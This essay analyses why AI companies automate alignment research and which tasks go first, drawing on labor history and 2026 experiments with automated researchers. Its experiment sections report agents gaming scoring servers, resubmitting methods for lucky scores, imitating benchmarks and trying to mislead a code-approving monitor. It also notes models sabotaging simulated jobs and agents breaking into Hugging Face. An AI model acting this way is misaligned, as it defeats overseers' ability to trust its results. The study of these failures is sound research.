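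A task that fits these predictors may still stay manual until the employer can also change the work around it. Connecting a local telephone call was common, repetitive and easy to check, yet AT&T took decades to automate it because so much else depended on the operators. The cotton planters waited to mechanize for a similar reason.

### Where scarcity changed the order

In most of these cases, labor shortages affected when tasks were mechanized but not in what order. The Napoleonic Wars brought the threshing machine to southern England sooner, but farmers would probably have mechanized threshing before reaping without them. Cotton planters needed more people for picking than for any other task, but it was among the last they mechanized. AT&T's shortage of operators gave it a reason to automate sooner, but it still started in each city with local calls, which were the easiest to automate.

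Scarcity changed the order in which crops were mechanized in the 1960s, when inventors turned toward those that had depended most on braceros. Processing tomatoes were probably mechanized before some crops whose growers had lost fewer workers. But that was possible only because Hanna and Lorenzen had already spent years on the problem, with little encouragement from the industry. Lettuce growers had at least as much reason to want a machine but could not get one that worked.

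Growers who could not mechanize picking sometimes mechanized related tasks instead. The Center for Immigration Studies reports that workers in several crops had carried produce by hand in boxes weighing 50 to 60 pounds. After the braceros left, growers switched to 1,000-pound bins and moved them with forklifts. Forklifts reduce the number of people a grower needs for work other than picking. A shortage of workers for a task that machines cannot do may therefore lead an employer to automate a related task, and a company short of senior researchers could do the same.

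## Why AI companies are automating alignment research

AI companies are short of senior alignment researchers and are handing alignment work to AI agents, but the shortage may not be the reason. The companies might use agents because agents are cheap. They might be trying to keep up with capabilities research, which is speeding up, or fear that competitors will overtake them if they wait for people to do the work. They might also expect future AI systems to become too complicated for people to study without help.

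Training more alignment researchers should reduce automation only if companies are automating because they lack researchers. If they are automating because capabilities research is moving fast, slowing that research would reduce automation more than hiring would.

### The reasons companies give

In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Their reason, quoted in Transformer, was that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Existing ways of aligning AI depend on that supervision. This reason doesn't depend on a shortage of researchers, because hiring ten times as many people may not help if no person can judge a system's work.

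The team broke up in 2024, and Leike took the same goal to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people only need to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust more than themselves to do it. They would not have to align a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than they are, by themselves. But in January 2026 he conceded that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His long-term plan therefore cannot fully explain why companies already use agents for work that people understand. It may explain part of it, because a company that expects to depend on automated researchers later has a reason to practice with them now.

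By 2026 Anthropic was talking more about speed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, first raises the question of how alignment can keep up now that models help build their successors, and then the question of what people will do once models are smarter than they are. In August, Anthropic wrote that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, "to let safety research keep pace".

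The researchers who built the agents come closest to blaming a shortage. Wen and colleagues had more research directions than people to pursue them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, write that progress is "still bottlenecked by human researcher time". They describe a slow loop in which someone proposes a training method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix works in new situations without damaging the model's other abilities. The bottleneck could mean that there are too few researchers or that each one is too slow. A larger staff could run more loops at once, but each loop would still take about as long.

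Statements like these are weak evidence of motive. Anthropic sells the models it wants to use as researchers, and keeping pace sounds better as a reason than saving money. What the companies pay and what they do in other kinds of research are better evidence.

### The price of an hour of research

According to Chen and colleagues, an automated alignment researcher (AAR) costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while they pay human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the cost of the processors on which the agents train other models. In Anthropic's April experiment, nine agents worked a total of 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22 per AAR-hour, including model training.

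The adoption rule compares a machine's cost with the wages it saves. If a person earns $150 an hour, an AAR-hour that costs $22 pays for itself by saving about 9 minutes of that person's time. If the AAR-hour costs $4, saving 2 minutes is more than enough.

If an automated alignment researcher (AAR) got as much done in an hour as a person, it would be cheaper than anyone paid more than $22 an hour. Even beginners cost more than that. MATS gives its fellows $5,000 a month, which is about $29 an hour for a 40-hour week, not counting housing, meals and computing. For work of this kind, a company would therefore choose the agent over even the least scarce workers in the field, since no plausible wage would make them cheaper.

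But agents may get much less done in an hour than people do. In the April experiment, two researchers first spent seven days on the same problem. If they worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour. The agents cost slightly more, $18,000, but got much further. That money would buy 120 hours of human work, so using agents saved money only if people would have needed longer than that to get as far. The break-even wage is $90 an hour if people would have needed 200 hours, and $36 if they would have needed 500. A lower wage could therefore make people cheaper than agents on a problem where agents succeed mainly by trying a great many things.

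The August experiments look cheaper. Five agents worked on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours, so the model fees came to at most about $960 per failure. One researcher's proposal could take up to eight hours, which would cost as much as $1,200 at the same rate of $150 an hour. However, people also had to prepare the tests that the agents tried to improve on, reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers from every test they considered. This preparation costs the same however many agents use the tests, so it is easier to justify when a company automates on a large scale.

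AI agents are sometimes more expensive than people. The Decoder describes METR's "expenditure horizon" as the point at which this happens. Newer models should move that point. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26 percent fewer steps on average.

Low cost is reason enough for AI companies to use agents for well-specified experiments, even without a shortage of researchers. A shortage could still lead companies to choose agents for tasks where an agent and a person cost about the same, or where a researcher's time is worth much more than their pay.

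### Junior work and senior judgment

An average wage does not distinguish junior from senior researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the best methods. Junior researchers would otherwise do much of the searching. Deciding whether a test measures the right thing takes more experience.

Agents may also replace part of that experience. Anthropic suggests they could make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas cheaply. When Chen and colleagues gave agents starting ideas from experienced researchers, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But the researchers averaged only 2.5 years in AI safety, and every agent had a numerical score to improve, so somebody had already decided what was worth measuring. Anthropic thinks the main bottleneck could move from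 proposing ideas to evaluating them.

Whether a shortage of senior researchers makes agents more attractive therefore depends on how much senior time the agents take up. Suppose an AAR-hour costs $22 and replaces an hour of junior work at $150. The agent is worth using as long as any extra senior time it needs is worth less than the $128 difference. If a senior researcher's hour is worth $300, the agent can take up about 26 extra minutes of senior time. If a worse shortage raises that value to $1,000, the limit falls to less than 8 minutes. So when agents need extra senior time, a worse shortage makes them less attractive, as Acemoglu's theory implies for technology that complements the scarce workers.

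If agents need less supervision than juniors, the effect reverses. A junior may take up a mentor's time for months and then leave, while an agent needs only instructions and a review of its results. A company short of supervisors would then have a reason to replace juniors with agents, and a stronger one as supervisors became scarcer. This seems the most plausible way for the senior shortage to drive automation.

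Agents produce so much that it is hard to know which case applies. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. Spending half an hour checking each one would take a person about 800 hours and cost about $120,000 at $150 an hour. The model fees for ten teams of five agents would be at most about $9,600. Chen and colleagues had the agents explain each method in a short paper before seeing any results, and had Claude check the code and look for cheating, rather than checking everything by hand. At this scale, agents can save senior researchers' time only if machines also do much of the checking.

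### The comparison with capabilities research

People who work on safety make up 3.4 percent of the staff at four large AI companies, by Olson's count. If companies were automating alignment research mainly because so few people do it, they should be automating it faster than capabilities research, which has far more staff. If they are automating both equally fast, the main reason is more likely to be one that applies to both.

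The best evidence on capabilities research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team reviewed staffing records, employee surveys, and compute and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

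Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive they have to become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because researchers find better algorithms and companies use more computing power to train the models. Suppose each used to account for half of progress. If the pace of progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for two to three times.

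Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple Cobb–Douglas model that gives labor and computing equal importance, research output R depends on labor L and computing for experiments K:

R = √(L × K)

If K follows its old path, tripling R takes nine times as much labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve. Kwa (2026), also at METR, had earlier calculated a lower figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

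Cotra adds that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done in a day as one, because they have to coordinate and some steps cannot begin until others are finished. Agents can shorten the steps themselves, so even a company with all the researchers it wanted would find them useful.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment research, but it does not seem to be ahead. In April, Anthropic was still asking whether models could give alignment researchers "the same kind of uplift" they gave people building new models. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models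 Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic is therefore probably automating capabilities research at least as fast as alignment research, so the small number of alignment researchers is unlikely to be the main cause of the automation.

The comparison covers a single company and measures how fast models improve, which is only indirect evidence of how much work agents do. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

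Capabilities researchers may be scarce too. A company can employ thousands of them and still want more than it can find at current pay. The comparison is evidence against a cause specific to alignment, but it doesn't rule out a general shortage of people who can do AI research.

### Competition and the choice to slow down

A company that cannot do enough alignment research for its next model could build the model more slowly. AI companies have mostly been reluctant to do this, partly because of competition.

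Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If two companies both slow down, each gets a result worth, say, 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer the result of slowing down together. A report that Fudan University summarizes similarly argues that a company that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. The report proposes a pause that companies in several countries would begin together and that others could verify.

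Competition explains why AI companies hurry better than it explains why they automate alignment research, since a company in a hurry could just do less of it. Such a company has a reason to automate if it also needs the research, perhaps because business customers want truthful models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options".

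Yet companies can slow down. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In 2023, he had seen little point in a slowdown, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behavior from the weak models of that time. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

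Two months later Anthropic acted on this, though on a much smaller scale. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it judged its alignment and security not yet good enough for the next generation. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

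The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that delaying the training run would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research would continue (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The group expects that doing this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

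The delay gives alignment researchers six more weeks before this particular model starts training, which is useful if they have a specific fault to fix. But it gives them only three more days before AI becomes dangerous, which is far too little for anyone to train new researchers. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, even if AI speeds up safety research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already complained in Fortune (2026) about temporary slowdowns that companies choose case by case. He wants all the leading companies to pace their work predictably, in a way that outsiders can verify.

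Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as a commenter points out on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the company can move them now, it could probably have moved at least some of them earlier.

### Scarce relative to the pace of capabilities

Someone who believes that scarcity drives automation can reply that alignment researchers are scarce relative to the pace of capabilities research, however many there are. Suppose each new generation of models needs 100 researcher-years of alignment work. A company that builds one generation a year needs 100 researchers. If it starts building two a year, it needs 200 and has a severe shortage, even though nobody has left.

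Hiring could not fill that gap quickly. The whole field is growing by an estimated 21 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 3.6 years, while METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled in roughly one year.

This reply is correct, since rising demand alone can cause a shortage. It is also more consistent with Anthropic's stated wish to keep pace than an explanation based on headcount is. Several of the rival explanations then describe parts of the same process. Cheap agents speed up capabilities research, competition discourages companies from slowing down, alignment research falls behind, and the companies use more cheap agents to catch up.

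However, the reply implies that the remedy is to slow development rather than train more researchers. The original 100 researchers would be enough if companies went back to building one generation a year, but even a very successful training program would fall behind if they kept accelerating. A company partly controls its own pace, so it can create the shortage that it then gives as a reason to automate.

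A company that slowed down until its researchers could do all the alignment work would still save money by giving agents the well-specified experiments. It would have much less reason to give them tasks on which their work is hard to judge, because its researchers would have time for those tasks. With more senior researchers, companies would probably still use as many agents for routine experiments, but they might be able to keep people in charge of the harder judgments for longer.

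## Which alignment tasks are being automated first

AI companies gave AI agents the coding first, then the running of tests, then much of the monitoring and auditing of models. In 2026 they began to let agents search for new training methods. People still do the work where the shortage is worst and senior researchers are most needed, which is choosing most of the research questions and making the overall safety assessment.

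### From coding to audits

Coding changed fastest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits in early 2025. These figures cover the whole company, but much of the work in a project like the blackmail study is ordinary programming, so the change affects alignment researchers too.

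An agent that can write code can also run an experiment and improve it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

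Monitoring means watching what an AI agent does and flagging anything it should not be doing. It is harder to say when its automation began. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Researchers who experiment with automated research also use AI monitors to check that their agents follow the rules.

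Agents now also run many of the audits that look for misaligned behavior. Anthropic says it turned to agents because models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. It has used its auditing tool, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind has a similar tool. *Gram* (2026) describes how DeepMind used it to put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, often because they were overeager.

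### Following a procedure and doing research

In all of these tasks, people can design a procedure and have AI systems carry it out. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls this *pipeline automation* in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). In *research automation*, AI systems also come up with the ideas and test them. Using an agent to run red-teaming attacks designed by people is pipeline automation, but it becomes research automation if the agent also invents a new kind of attack and compares it with the old ones.

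Pipelines can take over a task gradually. Researchers had language models write large sets of simple test questions in 2022, long before agents wrote most of Anthropic's code. Hobbhahn expected agents to build complicated test environments next, while people still decided which dangers to test for, and to take over that decision last. The order of automation therefore depends on how much of a task an agent must do before the task counts as automated. Test writing came before programming if partial automation counts, but agents could program with little help before they could audit a model with little help.

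Hobbhahn imagined agents that could first handle well-scoped research projects lasting 30 minutes, then 4 hours. Later they would handle projects of 8 hours or more, and finally several months, even if these were poorly scoped. In April 2025 he doubted that models were good enough yet for much of this. He expected quick progress in monitoring, where small changes to prompts and training data can help a lot. He thought *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, would be harder to automate than most capabilities research because the field still lacked basic concepts.

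A year later, agents did very well on a problem in scalable oversight. They worked for days, longer than Hobbhahn's third stage requires, but only because people had already reduced the problem to a single score. Agents could work for long periods before they could work on vague problems. A problem's field seems to matter less than whether someone has found a way to score the answers.

### Four levels of automation

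Handing more of the research to agents also changes what people have to check. In *Automation collapse* (2024), Irving, Korbak and Hilton distinguish three levels of automated safety research and mention a fourth:

1. People write the overall method for making an AI system safe, and AI systems fill in details.
2. AI systems write the method, and people check it by looking at test results.
3. AI systems write the method, and people also read it and judge the reasoning behind it.
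4. People trust the AI systems to know when they are right and do not check.

Kutasov and colleagues were working at level 1 when they decided what kind of advice to train Claude on and had Claude write the examples. An agent that invents a training method and gets back a score works at level 2, unless someone studies the method itself.

Irving and colleagues argue that level 2 still faces the hard theoretical problems, even though people can use tests to show that a method works without understanding why. To rely on the tests, people need a reason to believe that they would expose an unsafe method. That reason has to cover the agent, its environment and the tests together. People designed that whole arrangement, so it is itself a human-written safety method with details filled in by AI. Irving and colleagues conclude that level 2 "collapses" into level 1 and needs the same scrutiny as any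 other level 1 method.

They don't rule out level 2, since it might still be much faster. They advise writing down, before starting, the argument for trusting the arrangement, and then asking whether the same argument would support a simpler one with a weaker model and less freedom for the agent. Level 3 avoids the collapse, but somebody has to read and judge what the agents write. Senior researchers are the obvious candidates, so a company short of them has a reason to stay at level 2.

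### April 2026: a weak teacher and a strong student

Both of Anthropic's main experiments with automated alignment researchers (AARs) mostly fit level 2. In the April experiment, agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model represents people, and the strong model represents a future AI smarter than they are.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The smaller, weaker model labeled the training examples and made many mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train the stronger model on these labels without teaching it the mistakes.

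The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). Let w be the weak teacher's accuracy, c the accuracy of the strong model when trained on correct labels, and s its accuracy when trained with only the weak teacher's help. Then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6 percent accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4 percent.

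Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The agents had separate workspaces, shared their findings on a forum, and could send predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. When they could choose their own, they tended to start with an experiment that needed little compute and run full training only if it worked.

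Many of the methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then trained it more slowly on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar texts, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

The researchers tested whether two of the methods also worked for judging math answers and computer code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where it scored about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

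The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up reports a PGR of only 0.78 for it in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the model's judgments was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the methods don't work on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

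The comparison with people is also biased toward the agents. The researchers were tuning existing methods, and the agents started with working versions of those methods. The agents could also submit unlimited answers, which let them practice on the test that produced their final score.

They used this access in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best by luck, and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would take the five examples it was least sure about, change its predictions for them one at a time, and see whether the score went up.

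On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also learned to tell which AI model had written a solution and which models made more mistakes. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but when they fixed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

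### August 2026: ten alignment failures

The August experiment covered work closer to what alignment teams do before releasing a model. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and *jailbreaks* (complying with a harmful request because the user disguised it). Agents tried to train each failure out of a small open model.

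Agents first surveyed earlier research. Five AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method in a short paper and submitted the code to AI monitors, which rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behavior of a stronger model. If the monitors approved the code, the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see.

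Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, the ordinary average is 50 percent but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions.

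For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and Petri's simulated conversations showed less of the bad behavior in almost every comparison. The improvement did not carry over when agents worked toward only one benchmark, so this approach needs several good tests of the same failure.

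Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do this. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability tests.

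Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The people could not test an idea, see why it had failed and try again, which is most of a researcher's normal work. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of typically 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. The results on the hidden benchmark and Petri show that the improvements were real, but not how the agents would have compared with people who could revise their ideas.

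The agents mostly applied known methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on an earlier paper. Chen and colleagues then tried accepting only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel. In Petri's audits, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

An AI monitor read the record of all 1,601 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. The researchers excluded all 39. Only one had reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method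 that already worked well.

The figure covers only cheating that the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues gave no comparable rate for April, so the two experiments do not show whether cheating has become rarer.

In a last test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. This version had received some, but not most, of the alignment training Anthropic normally gives a model before release. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65 percent. The released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training.

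That is impressively close for so little data, but the comparison covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, while Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for much more. The agent also chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues seem to have become more careful about such claims. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

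### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

In both experiments, people chose the problem and the agents chose what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose what to try next. It used eight AI research tasks, at least one of which involved making models resist manipulative prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Every participant had the same coding agent and up to 40 hours on one processor, so the comparison did not depend on coding ability.

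The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match an expert's result. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

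The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or noise. The best human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure it.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found no truly new component in any of them. The experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

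Alignment researchers often have no reliable score to work toward. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the practice scores from the models on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts were never tested without a score. But one would expect roughly this drop if agents depend heavily on clear feedback.

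Other tests suggest that models generate ideas better than they rank them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose small experiments based on seven recent papers about language. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals as sound, valuable and new. The models' favorites matched the judges' more often than chance would predict, but Kanke found no clear evidence that the rankings worked better than picking the experiment a model had written first.

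*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether a model can judge which of two AI safety proposals is better, a choice that comes earlier in a project. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77 percent, but the study had selected pairs for which they were confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers had agreed only 53 percent of the time. If experts disagree this much, a developer has little to train a model on, and people will struggle to tell when the model has become good at the task.

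Agents may take over small decisions about research direction first. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice while working with Claude, and asked older and newer models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. This suggests that the models are improving, but because the test included only poor human choices, it doesn't show that they have better judgment overall. Anthropic still sees Claude as far behind people in choosing goals.

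The overall safety assessment is further from automation because it depends on the kind of judgments that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. However, agents already supply much of the evidence for it through audits and tests.

### How well the history of machines predicts this order

Employers tended to mechanize farm and factory tasks first when the work was high-volume and uniform, the results were easy to inspect, some damage was tolerable, and the product could be changed. The table rates alignment research tasks on the same five features. The ratings are rough judgments, where 2 means that a feature strongly favors early automation, 1 that it somewhat favors it, and 0 that it hardly does. The product counts as changeable if researchers can reshape the task to suit an agent, for example by turning a failure into a benchmark.

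| Task | Volume | Uniformity | Cheap inspection | Tolerance of damage | Changeable product | Total | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Agents write most of it at Anthropic |
| Running set experiments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Agents match or beat skilled people |
| Monitoring agents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | In regular use |
| Auditing and red-teaming | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | In regular use at Anthropic |
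| Searching for training methods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Successful experiments |
| Choosing the next experiment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Agents match experts when they have a score |
| Choosing research questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Mostly people |
| Overall safety assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | People, using evidence from agents |

The totals put the right tasks at the top and bottom, but this is less impressive because anyone rating the tasks now already knows which ones agents do. The expert who judged which tasks machines could have done by 1900 had the same problem.

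Monitoring and auditing, in the middle of the table, fit the pattern badly. Companies automated them early because there was too much for people to read, even though a missed fault can do serious harm and may go unnoticed. The alternative to an AI monitor is often no monitor, so even an unreliable one can be worth having.

The search for training methods was automated later than its total suggests. An agent can't search on its own until it can write code, run experiments and interpret the results. The cotton planters had a similar reason to wait for the mechanical picker before buying a tractor, since the value of automating one task depended on whether the others were automated too.

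The historical predictors also leave out training data, which is on Africa's list of properties. Companies can train models on an enormous amount of code, but there are few records of experts choosing good alignment questions or weighing the evidence about a whole model.

Easy inspection is less reassuring for AI agents than it was for farm machines. A bad threshing machine left grain in the straw, where the farmer could see it. Wen and colleagues' agents looked for ways to get a high score without solving the problem, so even when a test was quick to run, it could take a lot of work to check whether the score was trustworthy.

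The gaps between automating one task and the next are also much shorter. Cotton growers waited decades between the tractor and the mechanical picker because each needed its own inventions. A single AI model can write code, audit another model and design experiments, so a better model can improve all of this work at once. Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to running the April experiment in little more than a year. Even if agents take over the hardest judgments last, people may not have long to learn from automating the easier tasks.

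This order suggests that companies choose tasks mainly by what agents can do, as most employers did with earlier machines. They have mostly automated tasks that support senior researchers' judgment, rather than the judgment itself.

### The pull of existing benchmarks

Agents may also affect which alignment problems get attention. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had studied widely and could measure with public benchmarks. If a failure is new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have built a test, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against", meaning no score to improve.

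The speed of experiments also matters. The August agents could try so many methods because each took about 30 minutes to train. As Chen and colleagues point out, some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and testing a remedy for them would take many long runs. A manager who compares results per month would have reason to favor the quick problems even if the slow ones were more dangerous.

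A benchmark can also make a failure look smaller than it is. For example, the August experiment defines deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it knows to be false. A model could deceive people in other ways, such as leaving out an important fact. An alignment team that works only on standard failures could miss others that its tests don't cover.

Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, that agents will take over the well-specified problems and give people more time for vague and risky ones. Suppose a team has six researchers working on failures with benchmarks and four on everything else. If agents do the work of the six but need three people to build tests and check results, the number working on everything else rises from four to seven. But if the agents' low cost leads the company to run so many experiments that all six have to check them, that number stays at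 four, and the company gets many more results about known failures without having more people look for new ones.

No company seems to have published figures on how its alignment researchers' time has shifted since it began using agents, so it is unclear which of these is happening. The published experiments tend to involve measurable problems, but this is partly because researchers need a score to show that an agent has succeeded.

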